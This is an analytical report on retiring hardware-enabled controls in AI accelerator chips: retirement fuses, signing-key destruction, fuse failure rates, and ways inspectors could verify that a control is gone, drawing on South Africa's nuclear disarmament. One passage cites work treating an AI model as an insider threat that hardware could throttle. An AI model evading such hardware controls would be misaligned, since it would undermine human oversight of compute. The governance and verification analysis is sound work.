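An eFuse starts as a thin conducting strip, often silicon coated with a metal compound. To blow it, the chip sends a short, strong pulse of current through the strip. The pulse moves atoms out of place, which sharply raises the strip's resistance, for example from 200 ohms to more than 5,000. An antifuse starts as a thin insulating layer between two conductors, and a high voltage creates a permanent conducting path through it. With either type, the chip reads the original state as a 0 and the changed state as a 1.

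A typical chip reads its fuses each time it starts:

1. The power comes on, but the main processor waits.
2. A fuse controller passes a weak current through each fuse and compares the result with a reference value. The current is too weak to blow anything.
3. The controller copies the resulting 0s and 1s into registers, which are small, fast stores, and checks them for errors.
4. Wires from the registers switch other circuits on or off.
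5. The main processor starts and loads its firmware.

The fourth step comes before any firmware runs. If the designers also lock the registers until the next restart, the firmware cannot change what the fuses have switched on or off.

### Present uses

Chip makers use fuses to disable faulty or unsold parts of a processor in the factory. They also use them for security.

| Use | Effect of blowing the fuse | Example |
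|---|---|---|
| Preventing downgrades | The device stops accepting older firmware | Nintendo's Switch console |
| Recording tampering | The device keeps a permanent sign that it ran unapproved software | Samsung phones with its Knox security system |
| Closing debug access | Engineers can no longer inspect the chip through its test port | Many security chips |
| Recording a life-cycle state | The chip moves from one stage, such as testing, to the next | OpenTitan and Caliptra |

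Protection against downgrades isn't enough to retire a chip control permanently, because it only blocks firmware with lower version numbers. Suppose the approvers released an unrestricted version 8 as the final firmware, and each chip blew a fuse to rule out every earlier version. The approvers could still sign a version 9 that brought the restrictions back, and the chips would accept it.

Life-cycle states are a better model. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for the security part of a larger chip, and Petrie and colleagues suggest extending one of them to make a guarantee processor. Caliptra, started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, has three life-cycle states (unprovisioned, manufacturing and production), and fuses record the current one.

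After testing an OpenTitan chip, the manufacturer moves it into a production state that closes the test and debug functions. If the chip later develops a fault, someone with the right secret code can move it into a return state, which reopens those functions for diagnosis. The manufacturer can instead choose a version of the production state that permanently rules out the return state. The chip can also be put into a scrap state, in which it no longer works at all. Hardware decodes the state from the fuses and sends on and off signals to the rest of the chip, so firmware can request a move to a later state but cannot undo one.

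Of these, the irreversible production state is the closest to retiring a control, because the manufacturer permanently gives up a power over the chip and the chip keeps working.

### What the chip-control proposals say about fuses

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report on the flexHEG idea, proposes scattering thousands or even millions of one-time memory bits through the accelerator. The circuits that multiply numbers, for example, would stop working once a nearby bit was set. If sensors detected tampering, capacitors would supply the energy to set the bits. The report favours antifuses as a candidate because they are fairly simple to make and hard to reset. Ansari classes these fuses as a method of enforcement. They prevent the accelerator from running without the control, whereas a retirement fuse would ensure that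 it could.

The interim report also has an appendix on government overreach, which suggests legal or even constitutional limits on the rules, an international process for approving them, and a permanent right to return to a baseline ruleset. It also suggests making updates voluntary but preventing up-to-date chips from working with outdated ones. All of these would limit the rules while leaving the guarantee processor in control of the chip.

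According to the 2025 overview by Petrie and colleagues, David Dalrymple, who originated the flexHEG concept, wanted to go further and have the rules restrict all future rules, so that no update could, for instance, make chips report to an authority. Petrie and colleagues think this is most likely infeasible in early flexHEGs. Besides the problem of firmware that nobody could correct, someone would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for a chip to check. Even if it were feasible, they add, the people with power over the rules might not choose to "tie their own hands".

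None of the flexHEG reports appears to set out a procedure for retiring the mechanism. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) lists existing proposals, including kill switches, licences, verifiable reports and monitors on the links between chips, but no retirement procedure is among them. A company or government could have an unpublished design.

A retirement fuse would largely avoid the technical problem with Dalrymple's version, which is that the chip would have to determine whether a new rule was abusive. With a retirement fuse, the chip would only have to check that the right parties had signed one fixed order, which is about as hard as checking a firmware signature. The political problem would remain, because governments would have to agree to include the fuse before the chips were made and later agree to blow it.

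### The retirement sequence

Suppose that five governments, A to E, approve the rules for a million flexHEG chips. The designers have put a retirement fuse in the interlock. They have also added a direct connection to the accelerator that stays closed until the fuse blows. A short program in read-only memory, which no update can alter, can recognise a retirement order. The governments could then end the control as follows:

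1. The approvers sign a final firmware version and a retirement order, and publish both. The final version lifts every restriction, needs no licence and never expires.
2. Each owner installs the final version and checks that the chip works normally.
3. The owner loads the retirement order. The program in read-only memory checks the signatures and blows the fuse.
4. The chip reads the fuse back to confirm that it has blown, and restarts.
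5. At start-up, the hardware opens the direct connection and leaves the guarantee processor without power.
6. Once owners have retired nearly all the chips, the approvers destroy their signing keys.

If a chip's fuse fails to blow, the final firmware version still lets the chip run without a licence while the owner tries again to blow it.

The program that checks the order has to be in read-only memory. Otherwise, three of the five governments could sign an ordinary update that deleted the retirement procedure, leaving owners with a fuse they could not use. But a permanent program cannot be repaired, so it should do very little. It would also need a signature method that stayed secure for the life of the chip. Petrie and Aarne already want flexHEG signatures to resist future quantum computers, and that resistance would be essential for a program that nobody can update.

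Some parts of a flexHEG would complicate the bypass. The interim report notes that designers might cryptographically pair the accelerator with a specific guarantee processor, so that thieves could not use the accelerator separately. The fuse would have to end that pairing too, or the accelerator would stop as soon as the guarantee processor lost power. If the guarantee processor were built into the network card, the fuse would have to disconnect only the checking circuits, because the accelerator would still need the card to communicate.

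Leaving the secure enclosure active could be the most expensive oversight, because a retired chip could then destroy itself years later when its battery went flat. In the interim report's design, a battery keeps the tamper sensors running when the main power is off, and the chip disables itself if the battery fails as well. The fuse would therefore have to disarm the tamper response. Petrie and colleagues deliberately keep that response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A direct wire from the fuse to the tamper response could disarm it without giving the guarantee processor any way to set it off.

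Owners would also have to arrange another way to unlock their AI models before permanently turning off the control. A flexHEG can hold models in encrypted form, so that only approved guarantee processors can unlock them. Without another way to unlock the model it was bought for, the chip could still run other software but not that model. Some developers might never release their models to chips with the control turned off, because they couldn't be sure that the safeguards would stay in place.

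### A fuse that only firmware reads

A cheaper design would leave out the direct connection. Instead, the guarantee processor's firmware would check the fuse at start-up and skip all the rules if it had blown. This would work with the firmware the approvers released in 2035, but in 2040 they could sign a new version that no longer checked the fuse, which would bring back the restrictions even on chips whose fuse had blown.

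An engineer can test whether a fuse permanently disables the control by considering what would happen if the guarantee processor loaded the most restrictive firmware possible. In the cheaper design, that firmware would still restrict the chip. With the hardware bypass, it would have no effect, because the guarantee processor would be unpowered and off the path to the accelerator.

Even a hardware bypass ends only the control it is wired to. The accelerator has its own firmware, which the manufacturer signs. The licence Petrie designed in 2024 needs no guarantee processor. It relies on firmware checks, protection against downgrades and secure memory, and public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100 already has all three. A government could therefore order the manufacturer to include a licence requirement in an ordinary update for retired chips.

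Owners could refuse that update, but they would miss any fixes it included. The new control would also be weaker than a flexHEG, because without further hardware it would be open to physical attack, as Petrie concedes. The manufacturer could rule out such a control completely only by giving up the ability to update its chips. Few owners would want that, because they depend on updates to fix faults.

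### Why the signing keys should be destroyed last

Destroying the keys first would prevent anyone from signing new restrictions, but if the rules have a locking expiry, it would also shut down every chip.

Suppose the governments use Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration, in which the chips lock unless the approvers extend or replace the current rules. The rules expire on 31 March, and the governments destroy their keys on 1 January, intending to free the chips. Nobody can then sign an extension, a final version or a retirement order. On 1 April all million chips lock permanently. Their fuses are intact, but the program in read-only memory will not blow them without signatures that nobody can produce.

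The interim report treats the loss of keys as a danger to the whole system. One of its design requirements is that nobody should be able to delete the keys that authorise updates. It leaves to further research how the update process might fail, including through a deleted key.

Publishing the final version and the order makes it much safer to destroy the private keys, because a chip needs only the public keys to check a signature. If the files from 2035 have no expiry date, an owner who takes a chip out of storage in 2045 can still install the final version and blow the fuse without the private keys. This works only if a locked chip still accepts updates and can install the final version without the ones it missed.

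The approvers would also need time to find mistakes. If the final version crashed on one model of server after the keys were gone, nobody could sign a correction. The governments might therefore wait a year or two before destroying the keys. In that time they could still sign new restrictions, but these would affect only chips whose fuses had not yet blown.

The fuses and the destruction of the keys would each protect against some failures of the other. If one government secretly kept a copy of its key, which outsiders would find hard to rule out, the retired chips would still be safe. If a fuse failed, the approvers could not revive that chip with an update, as long as enough of them had destroyed their keys.

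Government A might also try to keep the control over chips on its own territory by forbidding owners to load the retirement order. This would be difficult if the chips were already set to lock when their current rules expired. The other governments could refuse to extend those rules, and A's chips would eventually lock while everyone else's ran freely. But if the governments had already installed permissive rules with no end date, A could leave the control dormant in its own chips for as long as it liked, at least until the keys were gone.

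### How many chips would fail to retire

Fuses do not always blow cleanly. The failure rate depends on the manufacturing process and the circuit, but suppose it is 0.1 per cent. With one fuse per chip, the attempt to switch off the control permanently would fail on about 1,000 of the million chips.

Designers could reduce this by using three fuses and treating a chip as retired if at least two of them read as blown. A chip then fails to retire only if two or three of its fuses fail. If p is the failure rate of one fuse and the failures are independent, the chance of this is:

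3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is 0.001, this is about 0.000003, or three chips in a million. The interim report suggests using a similar two-out-of-three vote to have three processors from different manufacturers check each other's decisions.

Requiring two blown fuses out of three protects against both failures to retire the control and accidental releases. Accepting a single blown fuse would almost eliminate failures to retire, but accidental releases would become more common. If one intact fuse in a million is misread as blown, about three chips in a million would escape the control while it was still in force, compared with about three in a trillion when two blown fuses are required.

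The estimate of three chips depends heavily on the fuses failing independently. The three fuses in a chip would probably share the circuit that supplies the pulse. If that circuit were too weak in one chip out of every 10,000, all three fuses would fail in about 100 more chips, raising the total to about 103. Separate supply circuits would help, as would a second pulse after the chip reads the fuses back, though a fuse that fails on the first pulse may well fail on the next.

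Owners who failed to act would probably cause more failures than faulty fuses would. If owners of 2 per cent of the chips never loaded the order, because the chips were in storage or the owners saw no reason to, 20,000 chips would keep a working guarantee processor. The final firmware could blow the fuses automatically after a few weeks of normal running. This would deal with owners who installed it and then forgot the last step, but not with chips that nobody had switched on.

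### If the danger returns

Once the fuses have blown, governments cannot restore the same control by signing another update. They must persuade owners to replace their chips. Petrie and Aarne's estimate of how fast flexHEG chips would displace others suggests this could take several years.

Governments may be unwilling to give up the control permanently. The American government kept the ability to restore the GPS errors after switching them off, which a fuse would have prevented. An AI control could also become useful for something else after its original purpose had gone. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* treats the AI model itself as a possible threat from inside the data centre and looks for hardware that could slow it down. Chips that had lost their guarantee processors would be less able to slow a model down.

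*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) separates conditions for relaxing an agreement from conditions for ending it. In its main scenario, the parties limit the computing power that may be used to train any one AI model, and raise the limit in steps as conditions are met. Updates suit these steps well because the parties can lower the limit again if they have made a mistake, while a fuse would suit only the final step.

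There is little precedent for writing a condition for that step. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces, climate change and the ozone layer, and found that none sets criteria for ending the treaty entirely. Most focus on what happens when one country wants to leave. Finke also expects AI companies to work hard to meet any condition for relaxing an agreement, whether or not the danger has passed, while others may try to keep the agreement in force after it is safe to end. Both sides would presumably try harder if the decision were irreversible.

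The approvers could reduce the risk by retiring the control in stages. They could lift the restrictions with an update, wait several years, and blow the fuses only if nothing had gone wrong. The designers could also provide separate fuses for enforcement and reporting, much as OpenTitan has several life-cycle states. Blowing the enforcement fuses would permanently remove the interlock's ability to block the accelerator, but the guarantee processor could still issue certificates. Governments might agree to give up the power to stop each other's chips long before they gave up the means of checking those chips. Some owners might also want to keep the certificates, for example to prove to customers that nobody had read their data.

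During these delays, the control is only dormant, and a change of government could end the plan to retire it. If the approvers never felt certain enough to blow the fuses, they would have the same power in practice as if the chips had no fuses.

### The off-switch as a target

A retirement fuse adds a new way to attack the control while it is in force. A state that wanted to train a forbidden model would need only one valid retirement order to disable the control permanently, rather than having to defeat the guarantee processor continuously. This gives a treaty partner a strong reason to reject the fuse, especially if it suspects its rivals of planning to cheat.

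The interim report includes a related requirement for the fuses that disable an accelerator in response to tampering, which is that nobody can maliciously trigger them in a large number of chips. The design meets this partly by leaving out any remote trigger, but a retirement fuse has to respond to a signed order from outside, so it needs other protection.

One precaution is to limit how many chips each order covers. If a single order worked on all one million chips, one leak before the agreed date could end the treaty. If each order covered a batch of 10,000 chips, the approvers would sign 100 orders, and a leaked order would free only 1 per cent of the chips from the control. They could also free one batch first and check for faults before freeing the rest. However, they would have to sign and publish the orders for every batch before destroying their keys, or the remaining chips could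 never be freed.

The approvers could also require more signatures for retirement than for an ordinary update, since Petrie and Aarne allow for different thresholds. But a higher threshold makes it easier to block a justified retirement. Suppose again that each of the five governments has a 10 per cent chance of misusing its key or having it stolen, and a 10 per cent chance of refusing to sign a justified retirement, and that all these events are independent.

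| Signatures needed | Chance of an improper retirement | Chance that refusals block a justified one |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 8% |
| Five of five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring four signatures instead of three cuts the risk of an improper retirement to about a twentieth but makes deadlock much more likely. Requiring five instead of four removes very little further risk in absolute terms and makes deadlock far more likely. On these figures, four looks like a reasonable compromise. But refusals, like thefts of keys, may not be independent, because governments would probably refuse for the same reasons at the same time.

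Major states would probably still demand a veto, as Aarne and Petrie expect them to do for ordinary updates. With a veto, any one of them could keep the fuses intact in every chip. An approver that wanted permanent control could accept the retirement fuse when the treaty was signed, present the control as temporary, and later decline to sign the order to blow it.

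## How outsiders could check that the control has been retired

Even if every approver signs, the fuses blow and the governments announce that the control is over, a data-centre owner in another country still has to decide whether to believe them. The owner's chips would run freely whether the control had been removed or was only dormant. The owner could check the chips' own status reports, but those would come from the hardware in doubt.

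Arms-control inspectors face a similar problem. Forden argued in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (2022) that disarmament is irreversible only if someone has verified it and something stops the country from changing course. A retirement fuse could stop governments from restoring the control, but outsiders would still need evidence that the fuse had worked. No single test can show that a chip contains no hidden control, so they would have to combine several tests.

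### Asking the chip about its fuse

Remote attestation is the cheapest check, because an inspector could run it on every chip in a fleet. It could work as follows:

1. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
2. A security processor in the chip reads the state of the fuse.
3. It signs the random number, the fuse reading and the chip's identity with a private key stored in the chip.
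4. The inspector checks the signature, using a certificate from the manufacturer.

A valid answer shows that something holding the chip's key reported a blown fuse, but not that the fuse is connected to anything. A manufacturer working with a government could build a chip that reports a blown fuse and still executes a hidden command. The hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang complains in *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, a post on his blog bunniestudios, that attestation makes users trust the vendor without giving them any way to audit it.

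Retirement also prevents inspectors from getting signed reports from the guarantee processor, the part they would most want to check, because the fuse has cut off its power. The processor could sign a report just before the final restart, but that would show only that the fuse had blown, not that the bypass worked. Later reports would have to come from the accelerator's own security processor, and Petrie and Aarne note that accelerator designs are generally proprietary.

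Attestation is better at detecting accidental failures than deliberate deception. For example, it would quickly identify chips whose owners had forgotten to load the retirement order.

### Running a chip after its last licence

An owner could test a chip by disconnecting it from the network and continuing to use it after its last licence expires. If licences had lasted 90 days, a chip that still ran at full speed after 180 days offline would probably no longer need one. The owner should restart the chip several times, because some designs cancel any unused allowance when the power goes off. The test should also include large jobs spread over many chips, since the old rules might have restricted only those.

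This is good evidence that ordinary work no longer needs permission, but it can't reveal a dormant control that a command could activate. bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) explains how a designer could hide a few kilobytes of memory in a small chip and activate it with a "secret knock", a particular sequence of numbers. The extra memory would not make the chip larger, and normal differences between chips would mask its power use. An inspector trying a billion sequences a second would need about 10<sup>22</sup> years to try every 128-bit sequence.

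As a stronger test, the approvers could sign a very restrictive firmware file before destroying their keys and make it work on only 20 named chips, ten retired and ten not. If the unretired chips locked and the retired ones kept working, inspectors would know that the file was genuine and that the fuse defeated it. Naming the chips would stop anyone from using the file elsewhere. But this would test only the official route into the chip, and a hidden control would presumably use another.

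### Comparing the chip with its published design

Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor's design to be open, so that experts can analyse it and compare it with scans of randomly selected chips. If the published files included the retirement fuse, experts could trace its connections and check that blowing it bypasses the guarantee processor.

Even an open design can contain a weakness that nobody notices. Aarne and Petrie mention two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, in which the National Security Agency may have planted subtle flaws. They suggest that rival countries review the design together and make the designers justify each choice. Alternatively, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. This would make a hidden command from one bloc harder to use while the control was in force, but retiring the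 control would then require disconnecting both processors.

Publishing the design of the whole chip would also be hard. bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x* describes a security chip that Huang helped create. Its makers have published the design of every part that computes on data, but not of some parts that only carry data or supply power. Huang concedes he can't rule out backdoors in those. He also says that open security chips tend to score worse in certification, because evaluators count a flaw as more serious if it is easier to find. Banks and governments buy certified chips, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to keep their designs secret.

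An AI accelerator is far larger than Huang's chip, and most of its design is unpublished. Petrie and Aarne point out that spreading flexHEG parts throughout the accelerator would make them harder for an attacker to disable, but also harder for outsiders to audit. They propose keeping the guarantee processor in separate blocks whose design the manufacturer could publish. This would help inspectors check the declared control, although an undeclared one could still be elsewhere in the accelerator.

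### Looking inside the chip

Silicon is transparent to some infrared light. Huang (2023) uses this to photograph a chip's circuits through its back, with a light source of about 1,050 nanometres and a slightly modified digital camera. The method does no damage and works on chips already mounted on a circuit board, so owners can examine the same chips they will go on using. The package must leave the back of the chip exposed and ideally polished. Inspectors of an AI chip would also have to remove its cooling equipment and open the secure enclosure. Opening the enclosure would be safe only after the fuse had disarmed the tamper response.

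Infrared imaging is too coarse to show individual transistors or most of the wiring. According to Huang's project update, it can give a rough count of the logic gates in a chip made with 130-nanometre technology. At 22 nanometres, it can still rule out hidden additions larger than a couple of dozen flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit).

AI chips are much denser. Ansari reports that the Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors. The chip measures roughly 814 square millimetres, so it has nearly 100 transistors per square micron, and the smallest detail in Huang's images would cover about 100 of them. Ansari also reports that one of the licence-checking blocks in Petrie's off-switch design would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. A hidden block of that size would contain about one two-millionth of the H100's transistors.

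The infrared method would therefore be much more useful if the guarantee processor were a separate chip made with older technology. Huang expects to use it mainly for chips that store secret keys, which don't need the latest manufacturing process.

He combines the images with an electrical test called a scan chain, which feeds patterns of data through the chip's circuits and checks the results. A chip designed to deceive inspectors could detect the test and behave correctly until it ended, but it would need extra circuits to do this, and the images limit how many it could have. Manufacturers often close the scan chain permanently before selling a chip, so designers would have to leave it open for inspectors.

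Electron microscopes show far more detail, but technicians must first remove the chip from its package and strip off layers of metal to expose the circuits, which destroys the chip. The images are strong evidence about that chip but only indirect evidence about the ones still running. Even good images can miss a change in doping, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves. Inspectors should also use each chip's secret key to confirm its identity before they open it, because opening some of the enclosures Petrie and Aarne describe destroys the key.

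X-rays can produce detailed three-dimensional images of a chip without destroying it, but Huang says that only a few physics laboratories can do this and that imaging 20 cubic microns takes about three hours. Terahertz imaging might eventually suit retired chips better. *Researchers Uncover the Inner Workings of Chips* describes how it can show electricity flowing in a packaged chip. If it became precise enough, inspectors could use it to check whether a retired guarantee processor was still drawing power.

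### How many chips to check

Inspectors could not take apart a million chips, so they would examine a random sample. Suppose a fraction p of the fleet is unretired, and the test always recognises an unretired chip. The chance that n randomly chosen chips all pass is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one unretired chip, this must be no more than 0.05, which gives:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

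If the control is still in place on 1 per cent of the chips, inspectors need to test 299 chips at random to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that still has it. The sample rises to 2,995 if the share is only 0.1 per cent. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

If all 299 chips pass, inspectors can be fairly confident that less than 1 per cent of the fleet still has the control. But 1 per cent of a million chips is 10,000, enough for a large data centre. Finding one chip that still has the control would not prove cheating, because its owner may never have loaded the retirement order. If that were true of 2 per cent of the chips, a sample of 299 would have a 99.8 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The parties would need to agree in advance on how many failures to tolerate and how to investigate them.

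A weaker test requires a larger sample. If the test detects an unretired chip only half the time, inspectors need 598 chips instead of 299. No sample is large enough if all the chips share a hidden flaw that the test can't detect, because every chip would pass.

If a flaw is in every chip, examining a few very thoroughly might reveal what thousands of quick tests would miss. Inspectors could check the fuses of several thousand chips and also send a handful to a laboratory. A careful cheat might then put a hidden circuit in only 1 per cent of the chips. Inspectors would have to take apart 299 of them, destroying almost $9 million worth of hardware at an assumed price of $30,000 per chip.

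The calculation also assumes that inspectors choose the chips. An owner who chose them could hand over 299 retired ones and hide the rest. Limits on where inspectors may go can also keep unretired chips hidden. Suppose an owner has 50 data centres, all the unretired chips are in one of them, and inspectors may visit five chosen at random. The inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of missing that data centre, however many chips they test in the five they visit.

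Inspectors could instead draw serial numbers at random from the factory's records and ask the owner to produce those chips at short notice. This would work only if the records were complete.

### Witnessed destruction of the signing keys

If the control hasn't been retired on some chips, their safety depends on whether anyone can still sign new rules for them. The approvers could invite witnesses to watch them erase their signing keys and crush the devices that held the keys.

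The internet already has well-documented ceremonies for handling an important key. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) manages the master key of the system that authenticates domain names. Since 2010, staff have used this key only in scheduled ceremonies at two secure sites in the United States. They follow a published script, and volunteers from several countries hold the smart cards that unlock the equipment. ICANN streams the ceremonies and publishes the records. It replaced the original key in 2018 and deleted it from its equipment in 2019.

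Such a ceremony can show that a key is no longer in a particular device, but not that nobody copied it earlier. To show that as well, witnesses would need to watch the device generate the key, confirm that the device could not export the key in readable form, and record every backup. When the control is retired, they could check that the approver had destroyed the original and all the recorded backups. A government that made its key in private in 2030 could not convincingly show in 2040 that it had kept no copy.

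The k-of-n rule makes a single secret copy less serious. Suppose the chips need three of five signatures, and each government has a 20 per cent chance of secretly keeping a copy of its key, independently of the others. The chance that at least three kept copies is about 5.8 per cent. For a government that knows it destroyed its own key, the risk is 2.7 per cent, because three of the other four would need to have kept theirs. As with stolen keys, the risk would be higher if the governments' decisions were linked.

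Destroying the keys would not cancel a restrictive file that some approvers had already signed in secret. To guard against this, the approvers could give the last firmware release the highest version number the chips can accept. Chips with downgrade protection would then reject the secret file. However, the manufacturer would still have its own signing key, a problem no ceremony could solve.

### How inspectors verified South Africa's disarmament

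South Africa built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh, then dismantled them before telling anyone they had existed. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the dismantling in writing in February 1990. By September 1991 the country had melted down the weapons' enriched uranium, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and agreed to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

The inspectors' first task was to check South Africa's list of its nuclear material and sites. Demetrius Perricos, one of the inspectors, recalled in an interview published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, that South Africa had turned the bomb material into ingots and presented it as part of its stock. The list could therefore be correct without revealing the weapons. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported no evidence that the list was incomplete. Inspectors had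 visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert, where they saw a metal building and were told the air force used it for storage. Their report did not mention the two shafts that South Africa had dug there for nuclear tests.

De Klerk disclosed the programme on 24 March 1993. Officials had finished destroying most of its classified documents the day before.

The inspectors then had to establish what had existed and whether any of it remained. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes how they visited the sites, interviewed the people in charge and examined thousands of operating records from the plant that had enriched the uranium. They used these records to estimate how much weapons-grade uranium the plant could have produced, and the estimate was consistent with the declared amount. They compared serial numbers on surviving weapon parts with the log books. In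 July 1993 they watched workers fill the test shafts with sand and reinforced concrete.

Much of this depended on luck and on South Africa's cooperation. The inspection rules required the country to keep records for only five years, but many of its plant records went back to the mid-1970s. However, nobody had documented how workers took apart the first device, which South Africa had built to demonstrate its capability, or how much natural and depleted uranium had gone into the programme. The IAEA therefore concluded that it had found "no indication" that sensitive parts of the programme remained, which is weaker than saying that none did.

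Confidence that South Africa had declared all its nuclear activity took much longer to build. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that the IAEA's statement for 2010 was the first to include South Africa among the countries with no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. That was 17 years after de Klerk's announcement. According to South African History Online, some researchers still doubt that the country fully disclosed its uranium production and the foreign help it received.

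The IAEA inspectors also had to decide what counted as destroying a part. One condition was that restoring it would take at least as much time and money as designing or building a new one. Similarly, a chip control could reasonably count as retired if restoring it in old chips would be at least as hard as installing a new control in new chips.

Chip inspectors could also borrow the method of comparing production with stock. Suppose factory records show a million chips made, owners can present 940,000, and there is proof that 45,000 were scrapped. The other 15,000, or 1.5 per cent, are missing, and sampling the chips that were found can't show whether the control has been retired on the missing ones. This accounting works for chips and uranium because both are physical and somebody had to make them. It does not work for keys, because anyone with access can copy them without using up any material.

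South Africa's example suggests that a chip treaty should require governments to keep these records from the start and not destroy them until inspectors have finished. It should also give inspectors continuing access. South Africa issued a standing invitation to visit any site connected with the old programme, which let the IAEA return whenever new information raised doubts.

### What could convince owners, treaty partners and the public

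Owners, treaty partners and the public would worry about different things and have different access to the evidence.

| Evidence | Owners | Treaty partners | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed reports of fuse state | Find chips that failed to retire | Help if they trust the keys that sign the reports | Can see published totals |
| Running without a licence | Strong evidence for everyday use | Useful on chips they choose | Easy to understand as a demonstration |
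| Open design and imaging | Useful, mostly to large firms | Important, if their own experts do the work | Depends on independent experts |
| Taking chips apart | Too costly for most | Best chance of finding a shared flaw | Depends on who runs the laboratory |
| Witnessed key destruction | Matters most for unretired chips | Important, if they also saw the keys made | Can watch, but can't rule out copies |

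An owner mainly wants to know that nobody can stop its chips or read their logs. It can test its own machines for as long as it likes, and a company running only commercial services might be satisfied once its machines had worked without licences for a year. A defence ministry would want much more evidence, because an enemy could keep an off-switch hidden until a war.

Treaty partners also need to know that the others have not cheated. A government might fear that a rival had put a backdoor in the chips it exported, or had retired the control on its own chips early to train a forbidden model. Random inspections could address both fears, but they would give foreigners access to sensitive data centres. South Africa withheld the names of its past uranium suppliers even while it was cooperating with the IAEA. Ansari argues that chip treaties should aim for the kind of assurance the IAEA provides,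 where cheaters run a serious risk of detection, rather than perfect protection against tampering. Treaty partners might accept this standard for retirement too, especially if they could keep inspecting for some years afterwards.

The public would have to rely on other people's findings. South Africa told the IAEA how much enriched uranium it held but did not publish the exact figures, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004). Citizens could therefore know that inspectors were satisfied but could not check the figures themselves. Some of that uranium is still in the country, and in 2024 the government still treated its enrichment level as classified, according to Bloomberg's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024).

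Governments retiring a chip control could publish more than South Africa did, including the design files, the sampling results with every failure, and recordings of the key ceremonies. They could also let critics choose some of the chips and examine them in their own laboratories. People who distrust their own government might be more willing to believe a finding if a rival government and a civil liberties group each reached it separately. Some would still suspect a hidden control, and no test available today could rule one out in a chip with 80 billion transistors.

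## Whether replacing old chips would end the control

Governments could try to end a chip control by leaving it out of new chips and waiting for data centres to replace the old ones, which they do anyway. This would require no fuses. Nobody would have to inspect the old chips either, because once a chip is scrapped, its owner no longer has to wonder what is hidden in it.

Replacing old chips would make the control fade only if the new chips lacked it and the old ones stopped mattering within a reasonable time. AI chips look well suited to this approach because newer ones overtake them quickly. Nvidia has released a new generation roughly every two years since 2020.

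### When a generation leaves the frontier

Petrie and Aarne use data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, to estimate that a chip generation stops being useful for developing the most advanced models 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. They add roughly one to four years for manufacturers to build a new component into all the leading designs. They therefore estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG parts would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace chips without them.

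The reasoning used to estimate how fast a control could spread mostly applies to removing one too. If the approvers ended a programme at the start of 2035 and redesign took as long as before, chips without the control would take over frontier development between late 2038 and late 2042. Redesign might go faster if the guarantee processor were a self-contained block that engineers could leave out. An interlock would take more work to remove, because all the accelerator's data passes through it.

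The estimate covers only frontier development. Owners can keep a chip running for years after the leading developers have lost interest in it.

### The displacement formula

A simple formula shows how fast new chips would outweigh old ones. Suppose the world's installed computing power grows by a factor g each year. The total t years ago was then 1/g<sup>t</sup> of today's total. If owners have scrapped nothing, all of that older computing power is still running, so chips more than t years old hold this share of the total:

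share = g<sup>−t</sup>

Epoch AI found that the computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year since 2019. Its *Data Insights* for November 2026 gives the latest figure for AI chips in general, a factor of 2.6 over the past year. The table compares these rates with two slower ones.

| Yearly growth factor | Share held by chips over 3 years old | Share held by chips over 5 years old | Years until the old share falls to 10% |
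|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 6% | 0.8% | 2.4 |
| 2.3 | 8% | 1.6% | 2.8 |
| 1.5 | 30% | 13% | 5.7 |
| 1.3 | 46% | 27% | 8.8 |

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Ampere generation of chips, which includes the A100, made up 87 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's installed AI chips at the end of 2022 and 21 per cent two years later. The total computing power of the Ampere chips rose by about a tenth over the same period, so their share fell only because Nvidia sold so many newer chips.

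Part of the rise came from late sales. Figures from Epoch AI imply that Nvidia sold about 286,000 Ampere chips in 2023, after the next generation, Hopper, had reached the market. The countdown to the end of a chip control would therefore start when the last controlled chip was sold, which could be a year or more after the first uncontrolled chip was sold.

If Ampere chips had contained a dormant control, a government that revived it at the end of 2024 would have had much less power over AI development as a whole than two years earlier, but just as much over the people still using those chips. As chips age, they tend to pass to buyers who can't afford new ones or aren't allowed to import them, so the control would last longest for owners with little influence over the approvers.

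### Why growth could be slower when it matters

The formula's result depends heavily on the growth rate, which has been falling. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, but the more recent growth factor is 2.6. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

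Today's growth rate is also the wrong one to use, because the growth that would dilute the control would come in the late 2030s. On the estimates that Ansari cites, a chip control started now would not reach wide coverage until between 2032 and 2034. If the world's AI computing power grew by a factor of 2.6 every year, it would be about 14,000 times as large after ten years. Petrie and Aarne doubt that exponential growth will continue past 2030, because AI would start to need a significant fraction of the world's electricity, and they note that slower growth would lengthen their estimate.

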